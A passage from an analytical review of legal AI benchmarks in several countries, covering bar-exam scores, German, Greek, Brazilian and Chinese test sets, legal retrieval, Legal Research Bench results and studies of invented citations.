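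Julian Nyarko, one of LegalBench's creators, led a blind study in which professors at US law schools compared answers to students' questions. They preferred the AI's answer to another professor's 75 percent of the time, according to Stanford University's *AI outperforms law professors in blind study* (2026). Explaining the law to a student requires much of the same knowledge as an exam, but the student has already supplied the question.

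Choi and Schwarcz (2023), in *AI Assistance in Legal Analysis*, studied how GPT-4's help affected students' exam performance. Students did much better with it on simple multiple-choice questions but not on complex essays. Weak students gained a great deal, while the best students did worse than without it. JD Journal reports an average gain of 29 percentage points on multiple choice, while Duncan, in *High-flying law students perform worse in exams when using AI*, writes that students with AI scored 29 percent better. A student who starts at 60 percent would reach 89 percent by the first account and about 77 percent by the second.

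Choi and Schwarcz also graded exams that GPT-4 wrote alone. With basic prompts it performed like a mediocre student, but with the best prompts it scored higher than both the average student and the average student who had its help. Students' lack of improvement on essays may therefore be due more to how they used the model than to an inability of GPT-4 to write essays. Students can easily copy a multiple-choice answer, but to improve a draft essay they have to notice what is wrong with it and fix it under time pressure.

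### Exams made for people

A bar exam covers only a small part of a lawyer's work, but it is useful because the people who take it have similar training. The typical American candidate has spent at least seven years in higher education, including law school. Candidates who can state the rule on expert testimony have usually also read cases about it and argued over them in class. If recall, reasoning and practical ability tend to go together in such people, an exam that mostly tests the first two can also provide some evidence of the third.

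The strength of this link is open to dispute, even in people. Martínez notes that the Uniform Bar Exam tests general rules rather than the law of any particular state, and that answering multiple-choice questions is not what lawyers do day to day. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a survey of how people and machines grade legal answers, describes the exam case as a stand-in for the file that a lawyer or a court receives. Each step from the answer to a decision based on the score needs its own evidence. An examiner has to show that the mark reflects the quality of the answer, that the candidate would do about as well on other cases, and that people who do well on such cases also handle real files well. Experience with human candidates can support the last step for people, but it doesn't automatically carry over to a language model. *Caveat Lector* (2024) likewise argues that GPT-4's pass gives limited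 insight into how it would handle real legal problems.

The link is probably weaker in models. People take the bar exam without books, so remembering a rule is a sign that they studied. A model is trained on a huge amount of legal text, which Martínez compares to taking the exam with the books open. Its correct recall is therefore weaker evidence of its other abilities.

GPT-4's results support the same conclusion. Compared with first-time test takers, it scored at the 79th percentile on multiple choice and the 42nd on the written part. Martínez expects people's scores on the two parts to be highly correlated, so this gap would be unusual for a person, though it depends on the disputed essay marks. However, GPT-4 did as well on the practical tasks as on the essays, which is evidence against the conclusion.

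The grade o3 got in administrative law is a clearer example. For forty years, under a decision called *Chevron*, American courts deferred to a government agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in 2024, after o3's training data ended, and the Maryland professors blame this for the model's lowest grade. They call the problem fixable, and a model that could search for current law might well avoid it. But finding the governing law is part of doctrinal skill. A student who could earn three A+s would almost certainly learn in an administrative law course that *Chevron*, the field's most famous case, had been overruled.

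Abilities tend to go together in models too, since bigger models tend to do better on nearly every benchmark. An exam can therefore be useful for ranking models, but a pass is meant to show that a candidate has reached a certain level of skill. Even if models ranked in the same order on the exam and on drafting contracts, they could all draft much worse than people with the same exam scores, and a model that passed might draft worse than anyone the exam has ever licensed. To rule this out, somebody would have to give models and lawyers with similar exam scores the same practical work and compare the results. In *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz (2024) randomly gave some law students GPT-4 for realistic legal tasks. Those students worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently. The trial measured how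 useful the model was to students, not how well it would have done the work alone.

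## How does the test change from one legal system to another?

Benchmark builders often start from their own country's exams, and so adopt its examiners' idea of a good answer. A German examiner expects the answer to tie every element of a rule to the facts. A Brazilian examiner works from an official table that may give half a point for a correct statement and a tenth of a point for citing the right article. The same answer to Clara's case could score well with one examiner and badly with the other, even if both applied the same dog statute.

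### A German exam case

BenGER, the German benchmark by Nagl and colleagues, contains 596 exam cases and 531 short questions. The *Zeitschrift für das Juristische Studium*, a journal for law students, had already published 581 of the cases with experts' solutions. These cases range from early undergraduate exercises to material from the state examinations, which German lawyers must pass to practise. The team wrote the other 15 cases for the Benchathon, an event where people solved them too. The short questions are also new, and each requires a yes-or-no answer about a small case, with brief reasons.

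For an exam case, a model must write the whole solution from the facts, without searching for the law. The prompt specifies the opinion style, explains its four steps, and instructs the model to dwell on the hard points. Where several views are defensible, the model must present the main ones and choose between them.

GPT-5.4-mini then marks the solution against the expert's. The correct result earns up to 20 of 100 points, while legal knowledge and subsumption earn up to 15 each. Spotting the issues, choosing the legal basis, treating the main problems in enough depth and keeping to the four-step method are worth 10 each. The last 10 points are for outline, language and citations combined.

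The grader's instructions also give comparable points to a defensible alternative, such as the broad reading of "provoked" under which Jonas gets nothing. They rule out deductions for follow-on errors, which are later steps that are wrong only because of an earlier mistake. If a solution wrongly decides that Clara is not the keeper, it should not lose points again for concluding that she owes nothing.

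A solution passes with 50 points, which equals a 4 on the German scale of 0 to 18. The scale is strict, and about 30 percent of candidates fail the first state examination. A solution with 70 points earns a 10, the grade at which distinction customarily begins. A score in the low 60s is therefore better than it would be in an American classroom.

Nagl and colleagues tested twelve systems in May 2026. The table shows average scores and, in brackets, the share of answers that reached 50 points.

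| System | 15 new cases | 581 journal cases | 531 short questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 68.3 (93%) | 61.8 (83%) | 83.2 (87%) |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 69.3 (93%) | 58.7 (76%) | 83.1 (86%) |
| GPT-5.4 | 66.6 (100%) | 60.4 (78%) | 80.3 (82%) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 58.9 (73%) | 51.5 (50%) | 81.6 (83%) |
| Google's smaller model | 63.5 (87%) | 44.6 (26%) | 73.3 (76%) |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 58.6 (73%) | 49.7 (46%) | 71.8 (72%) |
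| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 56.1 (67%) | 50.1 (45%) | 73.5 (73%) |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 49.3 (47%) | 45.9 (30%) | 70.7 (73%) |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 49.4 (40%) | 44.2 (25%) | 69.8 (75%) |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 42.4 (27%) | 39.8 (13%) | 69.5 (69%) |
| Qwen3-235B | 41.9 (20%) | 35.9 (6%) | 67.3 (69%) |
| Llama 4 | 37.8 (20%) | 36.1 (4%) | 70.1 (75%) |

Google's smaller model was Gemini 3 Flash on the new cases and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite on everything else, so the steep drop in its score between the first two columns means little. The order of the top three systems on the new cases is also uncertain because there were only 15 cases. The journal cases give more precise averages, but they are public, so models may have seen them in training, and Nagl and colleagues did not test for memorised solutions. Every system still scored lower on the journal cases than on the new ones, probably because some journal cases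 are full state examination cases, which are harder.

On the short questions, Llama 4 and GPT-5.4 gave the right yes or no almost equally often, 77 and 79 percent of the time, but on the full journal cases they scored 36.1 and 60.4. A benchmark that recorded only the yes or no would have missed nearly all of that gap. Some of the gap may reflect length more than skill, since Llama 4's solutions averaged 709 words and GPT-5.4's averaged 2,649. But 709 words leave little room to work through a state examination case.

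### People with and without AI

At the Benchathon, 33 people wrote 220 solutions to the new cases. They were 14 law students, seven graduates, seven legal trainees and five people without legal training. Each had two hours per case. The organisers randomly assigned each task to one of two conditions. Participants could use statutes, legal databases, literature and the internet in both conditions, and in one they could also use any language model they liked.

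The 65 solutions written without AI averaged 50.0 points, and 52 percent passed. The 155 written with AI averaged 65.7 points, and 88 percent passed. GPT-5.4-mini also marked all of these solutions.

The three best models scored 17 to 19 points more than people without AI, although the people could look up the law and the models could not. This does not show that the models write better solutions than lawyers, because law students wrote more than half of the solutions without AI, and the trainees were the only people in the group practising law.

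Nagl and colleagues call the 15.7-point gain from AI a lower bound, because less experienced participants were more likely to skip the tasks they had to do without it. They may be right, but the 23 people who wrote solutions both with and without AI gained slightly less, 13.1 points.

People working with AI scored almost exactly the same as the four largest commercial models working alone, which averaged 65.8. Choi and Schwarcz found something similar with American exams. But the Benchathon's organisers did not record which models people used or how. Some participants may have greatly improved a weak model's draft, while others may have copied a strong model's answer.

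### Long answers and wrong norms

The models' case solutions mostly fail in two ways. Nagl and colleagues call a solution long but shallow if it has more than 2,000 words and earns at most half marks for subsumption and depth. In Clara's case, such a solution might spend pages on side issues and then settle in one sentence whether Jonas provoked the dog. Other solutions are well formed but argue from the wrong norms. One might work through all four steps under the general negligence rule and never mention the dog statute.

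On the journal cases, 992 of 6,959 solutions were long but shallow. The rate was 20.2 percent for the largest commercial models, 13.5 percent for open-weight models, which anyone can download, and 4.6 percent for the smaller commercial ones. These rates partly measure how much a model writes, because a short solution can be just as shallow without being counted. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged more than 2,600 words per solution, while Google's smaller model averaged about 700. The rates therefore don't show that the largest models are the most superficial.

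The 541 solutions argued from the wrong norms show the opposite pattern. The rate was 11.0 percent for open-weight models, 7.1 percent for the smaller commercial models and 3.3 percent for the largest. Only 119 solutions had both faults. Using the wrong norm is the more serious mistake in doctrinal skill, because careful work on the wrong rule is still of little use to a client. It is also harder for a lay reader to notice, since the solution looks the way a German solution should.

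BenGER can't show why models choose the wrong norms. A model may not know the relevant German statute, or may know it and fail to see that it applies. Giving the model the statutes would help separate these explanations.

### Greece supplies the statutes

In the Greek bar exam, candidates can consult the legal codes and must find and cite the right article. *GreekBarBench* (Chlapanis, Galanis and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 310 questions from the exam. In one question, a dermatologist's assistant burns a patient's face with acid from a mislabelled bottle, and the task is to decide who is liable. The assistant is liable under article 914 of the Civil Code for causing damage unlawfully, and the dermatologist is liable under article 922 as the employer.

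The model receives whole chapters of the codes, which always contain the correct articles. They average 62,000 tokens, or word fragments, about the length of a short book. This tests whether a model can pick the correct articles from a long extract, but the researchers have already chosen the chapters. *GreekBarRetrieval* (2026) provides no chapters and has systems search for the articles among 6,308 candidates.

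Official examiners give each answer one mark from 1 to 10 and have no explicit guidelines. Chlapanis and colleagues score the facts, the cited articles and the analysis separately from 1 to 10, then average the three scores. They also require models to cite the facts by number, which the real exam does not. The separate scores show where an answer went wrong. For example, an answer that names the right articles but omits the mislabelled bottle would lose points for the facts but could keep them for the articles.

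All the models scored lowest on cited articles, even though the prompt included the right ones. For GPT-4.1 the difference was small, with 8.0 for articles, 8.3 for analysis and 8.6 for facts. Gemini 2.5 Flash had the highest overall score of the 13 models at 8.40, followed by GPT-4.1 at 8.32. The average candidate scored 7.78, and a score of 8.87 marks the top 5 percent.

Chlapanis and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison with candidates is loose, because the exam committee marked the candidates and GPT-4.1-mini marked the models. Two Greek lawyers also marked five models' answers to the 2024 exam. All five scored below the average candidate, and the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got 7.55. Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4.1 were not among the five, so their lead over the average candidate depends on GPT-4.1-mini's marks.

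### Brazil publishes the points

In the second phase of the Brazilian bar exam, candidates write one legal document, worth 5 of 10 points, and answer four questions worth 1.25 each. They must first work out which document the case calls for, such as a lawsuit, an appeal or a contract. This is a practical form of issue spotting that a German case solution does not require. *Automatic Legal Writing Evaluation of LLMs* (Pires, Malaquias Junior and Nogueira, 2025) introduces OAB-Bench, which is built from 105 of these tasks in seven areas of law.

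The examiners publish a table that divides the points for each task into small amounts. In one question, a convicted man has died, and candidates must say whether his daughter Janaína can still ask a court to review the conviction. They earn 0.50 points for stating that review is possible and another 0.10 for citing either of two articles of the Code of Criminal Procedure. Such a table makes marking more uniform and can list several acceptable articles, but for this item it has no separate entry for how well the candidate argues. If Clara's case had such a table, the answer "Jonas did not provoke the dog" might earn most of the points without explaining what provocation means, although the exam's instructions ask for reasons.

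Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed all 21 exams, averaging 7.93 points against a pass mark of 6. GPT-4o passed 18, Sabiá-3, from the Brazilian company Maritaca AI, passed 16, and Qwen2.5-72B passed only five. Between 20 and 45 percent of human candidates pass a typical sitting, so these are strong results for models from 2024. However, OpenAI's o1 marked the exams, and the models could exceed the exam's limits of 150 lines for the document and 30 for each question, which may have raised their scores.

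*Magis-Bench* (Pires, Bonás and colleagues, 2026) tests the work of judges instead of lawyers. It contains 74 questions from eight Brazilian exams for prospective judges, and 16 of these require a complete judgment. In one, the federal government is suing a company for 200,000 reais in unpaid payroll contributions. The candidate must rule on every objection, including whether the claim is out of time and whether the contributions remained valid under the 1988 constitution. Unlike an advocate, who can leave out a weak argument, a judge has to address each side's arguments and decide between them.

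Four language models marked the answers against the official rubrics. Gemini 3 Pro Preview came first of 23 models with 6.97 out of 10, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash Preview with 6.67 and Claude Opus 4.5 with 6.46. On average, models scored 4.68 on the analytical questions, 4.39 on criminal judgments and 3.89 on civil ones. This suggests that drafting judgments is harder, but with only eight judgments of each kind, a few difficult cases could produce the same pattern. We also can't tell whether 6.97 would be enough to become a judge without candidates' marks for comparison.

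### China breaks skill into abilities

*LexGenius* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2025) divides legal competence into seven dimensions, eleven tasks and twenty abilities, and tests them with 8,385 multiple-choice questions on Chinese law. Besides understanding and applying the law, the abilities include judging the boundary between law and morality and assessing the law's effect on society. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Legal Applications* describes another Chinese test set, which scores answers on national security, public security, ethics and morality. Little of this would count as legal skill on an American bar exam. But LexGenius also draws on Bloom's taxonomy, an American scheme of educational goals, so its design does not reflect Chinese legal tradition alone.

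The single-answer format limits what the questions about values can test. Liu and colleagues had a language model rewrite exam questions that had several correct answers, and reviewers checked that each question in the benchmark had only one. Even the questions about law and morality therefore don't allow a second defensible answer.

DeepSeek-R1 scored highest of the twelve models with 64.5 percent, compared with 87.8 percent for six legal professionals. It trailed the professionals by 14 points on ethics, its smallest gap, and by 43 points on applying the law, its largest, although Liu and colleagues name ethics among the areas where models fall particularly short. Most of the twelve models were small or already old, such as GPT-4o mini, so the results are weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

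### Comparing scores across borders

GPT-4.1 scored 8.32 out of 10 on the Greek bar questions and 5.20 on the Brazilian exams for judges. These scores don't show that it knows Greek law better, because the Greek prompt contained the statutes, the exams select people for different jobs, and different graders used different rubrics. Scores can also vary widely within one country. Qwen2.5-72B scored 5.21 on Brazil's bar exam and 2.62 on its exams for judges, both in Portuguese and both marked against official criteria.

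Researchers have to separate the effects of language, available legal text, legal method and grading custom before they can draw conclusions about two countries' legal systems from a difference in scores. *Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) comes closest to separating the first two. It tested three models on the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, and on its Saudi counterpart, with the same questions in English and Arabic. Gemini answered 93 percent of the GDPR questions correctly but only 46 percent of the Saudi ones, and the other two models had even larger gaps. The language of the question mattered less, and its effect was inconsistent. Gemini did better in English, by 76 to 65 percent, while GPT-OSS did better in Arabic, by 64 to 55.

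The paper attributes the gap between the two laws to training data, which presumably contain far more text about the GDPR. This is plausible, but the study did not measure the amount of text, and the two laws also differ in content. LEXam's results fit this explanation, since the models it tested did worse on Swiss law than on general or international questions. Language may matter more when a model has to write a full answer. In the Greek benchmark, Krikri, a small model with extra training in Greek, scored 6.24, almost as much as a Google Gemma model that has more than three times as many parameters. The two models differ in other ways too, so this is only weak evidence that the Greek training helped.

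Including statutes in the prompt can partly make up for a lack of legal text in training. Chlapanis and colleagues do this, while BenGER and the two Brazilian benchmarks largely leave models to recall the law. Running each benchmark with and without the statutes would show how much of a score depends on recall.

No study covered here isolates legal method. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (2026), which covers six legal systems, shows that comparisons between countries can easily mislead for reasons other than method. Tasks with the same name can be different tasks in different countries. Accuracy on a single task varied by as much as 14 points with the level of the court, and the samples from different countries mix trial and higher courts in different proportions. An apparent difference between two countries may therefore come from the mix of courts sampled.

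*CrossLex* (2026) keeps the facts constant by pairing the same neutral story with several jurisdictions, each with its own conclusion and legal sources. If it used Clara's case, the dog and the garden party would stay the same, and the model would have to know where Jonas gets his money. This is a good test of whether a model applies a familiar rule in the wrong country. But in two of the benchmark's three tasks, the model selects or matches conclusions supplied to it, so those tasks cannot show whether it can distinguish the meat case as a common-law lawyer would, or work through the elements as a German one would.

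Differences in grading custom are also uncontrolled. To isolate their effect, German, Greek and Brazilian examiners could mark the same answers to Clara's case under the same invented statute. BenGER offers a limited check, because Nagl and colleagues also ranked the twelve systems without the 10 points for outline, language and citations. The ranking did not change on either set of exam cases, so these formal requirements don't explain why Gemini 3.1 Pro beats Llama 4. However, the other 90 points still follow German marking.

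Nagl and colleagues warn against applying BenGER's scores to other jurisdictions because the rubric rests on German grading conventions. They think civil-law countries share the underlying reasoning, which applies a statutory rule to the facts to reach a result, and that only the graded written form is German. But Gemini 3.1 Pro's 61.8 points also reflect its knowledge of German statutes and its agreement with a German expert about which problems matter most, and the pass mark comes from a German federal ordinance. A model could reason equally well about a Greek case and still fail because it did not know the right article.

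*Multi-Legal-Bench* proposes comparing Germany, Austria and Switzerland, which would let researchers keep the language constant while the law changes. It also proposes using decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court, which publishes in German, French and Italian, to change the language within a single legal system.

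## Can models find the governing law and cite it correctly?

A lawyer who took on Clara's case would look up the dog statute and check whether any later decision had changed its meaning. Many legal benchmarks leave this work out. BenGER requires models to recall the law, and the Greek benchmark provides the right chapters. Benchmarks that test this work use one of three tasks. In passage retrieval, a system must find the few lines in a large collection of documents that answer a question. In case retrieval, it must find earlier decisions that are relevant to a set of facts or an argument. In open research, a model gets only a client's question and must find the law, check that it is still valid and write an answer with citations.

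### Finding a passage

Many legal AI products use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which search software picks passages from a database and a language model writes an answer from them. In *LegalBench-RAG*, Pipitone and Houir Alami (2024) test only the search software. They took four datasets that LegalBench also uses and traced each annotated clause back to its place in the original document. This gave them almost 6,900 questions about 714 contracts, merger agreements and privacy policies. One question is whether the licences in a software agreement between Cardlytics and Bank of America are nontransferable. The correct answer is a 632-character passage in that agreement.

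Precision at k is the share of the first k search results that are relevant, and recall at k is the share of all relevant passages that appear among those k results. If a contract has four relevant passages and the first ten results include three of them, precision at 10 is 3/10, or 30 percent, and recall at 10 is 3/4, or 75 percent. If the first 50 results include all four, recall rises to 100 percent but precision falls to 4/50, or 8 percent. A search with low recall can miss an exception that decides the case, and even if the search finds the exception, low precision makes it hard to spot among the irrelevant passages.

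Pipitone and Houir Alami tested several search methods on a smaller version of their benchmark with 776 questions. The best method's recall at 64 was 84 percent for privacy policies but only 28 percent for merger agreements. They attribute the gap to the technical language of the agreements. Length may matter as much, since the average merger agreement is about fourteen times as long as the average privacy policy and contains far more wrong passages.

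The collection contains no statutes or court decisions, so these scores show how well software finds a clause in a contract and give little evidence of how well it finds the governing law. Each question also describes the document that holds the answer. In Clara's case, the equivalent question would be "Consider the dog statute; who cannot claim compensation?", which somebody can ask only after finding the statute.

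Jalocha and Michelsen (2026), in *CRAwLeR*, examine three retrieval benchmarks meant to test whether a system uses the context around a passage, and criticise how the builders chose their questions. The builders mostly reused questions from older datasets because those were available. They checked that each question had an answer somewhere in the documents, but seldom checked that finding it required context, so a system might score well without being able to use context. LegalBench-RAG, which is not one of the three, also reuses old annotations, but the criticism applies less to it because its task is to find the same clauses that the original annotators marked as relevant.

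Jalocha and Michelsen built a test around cross-references in Danish and Polish statutes. Under section 201 of one Danish act, the state bears the costs of the advisory scheme in section 163. Section 201 therefore answers whether the state pays for free advice to families of children with disabilities, but a reader can tell only by following the reference to section 163. They used a language model to write such questions and discarded any that an ordinary search could answer within its first ten results. The best recall at 10 was 55 percent on the 158 remaining Danish questions and 59 percent on the 300 Polish ones. When they checked 28 questions from each set by hand, 24 of the Danish and 22 of the Polish ones were sound, so flawed questions account for some of the failures. Still, following references between sections is a normal part of reading a statute, and few retrieval tests require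 it.

### Finding the right case

*CLERC* (Hou, Weller and colleagues, 2024) tests case retrieval using 1.84 million US federal decisions. Search systems receive a passage of about 300 words from a judge's opinion, with a sentence containing a citation deleted from the middle, and must find the case that the judge cited.

The best system without special training was BM25, a decades-old formula that ranks documents by the words they share with the query. It ranked the missing case in its top ten results 11.7 percent of the time and in its top thousand 48.3 percent. A small language model that Hou and colleagues trained on legal passages reached 23.2 and 68.5 percent. These results are from 2024, and newer systems may do better.

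BM25 failed on a case in which a judge had found that a party's written answers to a company called Elk Run were worthless because nobody had signed them under oath. The top result was a case that contains the name "Elk Run" 45 times. A lawyer would have ignored the name and searched for the rule on signing answers under oath.

The scores probably understate how useful the systems are, because CLERC treats the judge's choice as the right answer. Many decisions may state the same settled rule, and a system gets no credit for finding a different one that would have served equally well. *CanLegalRAGBench* (2026), a set of 532 questions on Canadian case law, reports that its automatic scoring also penalised systems for finding other relevant documents, and calls for experts to judge the results. In *A Reasoning-Focused Legal Retrieval Benchmark*, Zheng, Guha and colleagues (2025) tried to get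 closer to real research by having annotators look for supporting law much as lawyers do. Existing search systems struggled on their two tests as well.

Chinese benchmarks give a system the facts of a criminal case and a pool of earlier judgments to rank. Relevance is graded by annotators instead of being inferred from judges' citations. In *Charge as a Construct-Validity Factor in Chinese Legal Case Retrieval*, Liu, Tan and Liu (2026) asked how far those grades follow the criminal charge. They ranked the judgments by a crude rule that needs no trained model. It puts every judgment with the same charge as the given case first, then uses BM25 to order the judgments within each group. They scored the rankings with NDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when the most relevant cases are near the top of the first ten results.

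The crude rule closed 99.2 percent of the gap between BM25 and the best trained system on the LeCaRDv2 benchmark, and 84.3 percent on the older LeCaRDv1. On CAIL2022, which has only 40 queries, it scored below the best trained system.

The LeCaRDv2 result follows largely from the benchmark's guidelines, which reserve the top grades for cases that share the key elements of the crime. Among cases with the same charge as the query, 97 percent count as relevant, compared with 22 percent of other cases. Liu and colleagues therefore don't claim that any system merely matches charges. When they compared only cases with the same charge, the best system's lead over BM25 shrank from 0.103 to 0.026, so about a quarter of the lead came from finer distinctions.

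A charge is a legal classification, so working it out from the facts takes some doctrinal skill. The crude rule did not need that skill because it used the correct charges from the judgments. When software had to predict the charge, the rule closed 76.6 percent of the gap on LeCaRDv2 and 6.6 percent on LeCaRDv1, and did worse than BM25 on CAIL2022. But a lawyer usually knows the type of claim already and needs help finding the relevant cases within it. Jonas's lawyer, for example, has to find the dog-bite cases in which the injured person accidentally provoked the dog.

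### Researching an open question

*Legal Research Bench* (Drozdov, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests models on the whole task, with 413 questions on US law. In one, a Virginia haulage company chooses two refrigerated trailers from a manufacturer, and a finance company buys them and leases them to the haulier. The compressors fail after four months, and the manufacturer goes bankrupt without honouring its warranty. The haulier wants to know whether it can stop paying the finance company, and whether that company is responsible for the defects. A good answer has to recognise that this is a finance lease, a term the question never uses. Under Virginia's commercial code, a business that has accepted goods under a finance lease must keep paying even if they break down.

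Fifteen practising attorneys, averaging 15 years' experience, wrote and reviewed the questions, which took about four hours each. They invented new facts to make memorised answers less useful. For every question they wrote a model answer, a list of sources and a rubric averaging 9.4 criteria. Where the law might change, the question gives a date, and the model must answer under the law as it stood then. The team has published only five questions and keeps the rest private to limit contamination. It included a question only if attorneys could agree on the answer, so Jonas's claim would not have qualified.

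A model can search the web, search court decisions in the CourtListener database, read web pages, and query the documents it has fetched. It has three hours per question, though 95 percent of runs finished within about 50 minutes. An answer counts as correct only if it meets every criterion and passes a source check, which requires that every link work and lead to the authority it is cited for. GPT-5.4 grades the answers, after a trial in which its grades agreed well with those of three attorneys.

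The table shows the share of correct answers for thirteen models, all released between February and June 2026. The last two columns are averages per question for the runs with tools.

| Model | With tools | Without tools | Tool calls | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9% | 8.7% | 28.7 | $2.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0% | 6.8% | 66.8 | $7.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 38.5% | 7.3% | 52.1 | $2.46 |
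| GLM-5.2 | 31.2% | 3.4% | 45.1 | $0.91 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30.8% | 6.3% | 47.0 | $1.37 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 29.8% | 2.9% | 52.6 | $0.36 |
| GLM-5.1 | 27.6% | 3.1% | 43.9 | $0.39 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 25.2% | 2.7% | 37.9 | $1.44 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 23.2% | 4.1% | 50.7 | $0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8% | 6.5% | 21.5 | $0.79 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5% | 2.9% | 112.3 | $1.74 |
| Grok 4.3 | 15.3% | 4.1% | 24.4 | $0.24 |
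| GPT-5.4-mini | 12.6% | 2.2% | 94.4 | $1.90 |

Most differences between adjacent models in the table are small enough that chance could explain them. The only clear differences are between Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GLM-5.2 and between Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and Kimi K2.6. The low scores partly reflect the strict scoring rule, since Claude Opus 4.8 earned 85.4 percent of the available rubric points.

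Newer models do better, but the best still fails more than four questions in ten. On the live leaderboard for Vals AI's *Legal Research Bench* (2026), updated on 17 August 2026, Claude Opus 5 leads with 55.29 percent, about six points ahead of the next model. The leaderboard uses only the 208 test questions, so the comparison with Claude Opus 4.8's 42.9 percent is rough, but a gain of more than 12 points is too large for sampling error to explain.

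Nobody has reported how lawyers would score on these questions under the same rule, which would also fail a lawyer who left out one required point. An earlier Vals AI study compared lawyers with ChatGPT and three legal products, Alexi, Counsel Stack and Midpage, on 200 US research questions. The AI systems matched or exceeded the lawyers' accuracy, according to Legal Tech Monitor's *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025). The study did not include products from the biggest companies in the market (Legal IT Insider, *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*).

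### Tools, conflicts and effort

Without tools, Claude Opus 4.8 fell from 42.9 to 8.7 percent, and every model did worse than the weakest model with tools. Drozdov and colleagues infer from the strongest models losing the most points that their advantage lies in finding and reading authority, not in memorised law. The inference is weaker than it looks, because a model that scores 12.6 percent with tools can't lose 34 points. Claude Opus 4.8 kept about a fifth of its score, and GPT-5.4-mini kept slightly less. The models without tools also had to answer in one step, which may explain some of the loss.

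The same test shows that models remember a good deal of law, since Claude Opus 4.8 still earned 63 percent of the rubric points without looking anything up. That might be a decent exam result, but relying on the answer would be risky for a client because it doesn't show which parts the model remembered correctly.

All the models did worse on questions that Drozdov and colleagues label "reconciliation", getting 20.4 percent right on average, against 29.9 percent of the others. Longer rubrics don't explain the gap, since reconciliation questions have slightly fewer criteria. The label covers several kinds of difficulty. Models got 17.9 percent right when they had to say whether courts agree with each other, and about 21 percent when they had to compare jurisdictions or combine several bodies of law. When they had to resolve conflicting precedents, they got 25.6 percent right, close to the overall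 average of 27.2. Each of these groups has only 25 to 71 questions, but the models may have more trouble keeping track of several sets of rules than choosing between two contradictory decisions.

Questions that depend on whether a rule is still good law were no harder than average, and models answered 28.7 percent of them correctly. This supports the idea that search can fix mistakes like o3's reliance on *Chevron*. Scores varied more by field of law, averaging 44.2 percent on health law and 14.9 percent on family law.

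Models that searched more did not give better answers. Kimi K2.6 made four times as many tool calls as Claude Opus 4.8 and answered about a third as many questions correctly. Among newer models on the leaderboard, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol score 49.52 and 48.08 percent, but GPT-5.6 Sol makes about 173 tool calls per question and Claude Fable 5 about 40.

These figures compare different models, so they don't show whether more searching would help a given model. A weak model may search a lot because it fails to recognise good sources. Testing the effect of searching would require running the same model with different search limits. Longer answers were associated with higher scores, but GPT-5.5 came second with some of the shortest answers.

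Three models failed the trailer question in different ways. Claude Opus 4.8 made 38 tool calls and cited eight authorities, all genuine, but missed one criterion. Kimi K2.6 made 174 calls and met every criterion, but failed the source check because it cited no authority. Grok 4.3 never searched CourtListener and earned 76 percent of the points. All three answers count as wrong, although a supervising lawyer would need much longer to fix some than others.

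### Invented citations

The lawyer whose ChatGPT brief cited nonexistent precedents was using a general chatbot. *Hallucination-free?* (Magesh et al., 2025) found that commercial legal research tools also hallucinated, on 17 to 33 percent of queries, even though they search a database first, which should prevent invented citations. Those percentages cover false statements about real cases as well as invented cases, so they are not rates of invented citations. The study first appeared in 2024, and the products have changed since.

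CLERC offers an early measure of how much it helps models to have the sources. Hou and colleagues gave models the first part of a judge's opinion and had them write the next paragraph. They counted a citation as false if the judge had not cited the case in the judge's own version of that paragraph or mentioned it earlier in the opinion. When GPT-4o had the text of the cited cases, 6 percent of its citations were false, compared with 71 percent when it did not. Some of the citations counted as false may be to real cases that the judge did not use.

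*LegalCiteBench* (Chen, Yin and Zhou, 2026) tested 21 models from 2025 or earlier without search. The models were given descriptions of the legal problems in 1,000 US court opinions and had to name the authorities that each court had relied on. An American citation such as "466 U.S. 668" gives a volume, a series of reports and a page, and an answer counts only if all three match. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored highest, with 6.80 on a scale of 0 to 100 that combines precision and recall.

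This test is harsh because a court's list of citations is one of many that could support the same result, and the 400-token limit on answers may not leave room for every authority in a long opinion. The score therefore doesn't mean that 93 percent of the citations were invented. Chen and colleagues also report a "misleading answer rate" above 94 percent for 20 of the 21 models. This is the share of low-scoring answers that name a specific case or citation instead of admitting uncertainty, and some of those cases are real.

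The rate does show that models rarely decline to answer when they lack the information. Chen and colleagues also instructed three small models not to guess if they were uncertain. Llama-3.1-8B then declined to give a citation 37 percent of the time and Qwen3-14B 30 percent of the time, while Mistral-7B hardly changed. The instruction didn't make any of the three better at naming the right authorities, and it couldn't supply page numbers they had never learned.

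Models scored much higher when they only had to check whether a given case was the right authority and correct it if not. But Mistral-7B, a small and old model, came first with 96 points, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 got 70. Mistral-7B is unlikely to know more case law, so its score probably reflects something else, perhaps a habit of accepting or rejecting whatever case it sees.

Legal Research Bench provides more recent results for models that can search. In 4.3 percent of all runs, the answer met every criterion but failed the source check. Another 27.2 percent passed both, so about one in seven answers that met every criterion had a citation problem. This figure leaves out answers that also failed for other reasons, so it isn't an overall rate of bad citations. It also doesn't measure how often models invent sources, because an answer fails the check if it has no citations or if its link to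 a real statute is broken.

### Is looking up the law part of doctrinal skill?

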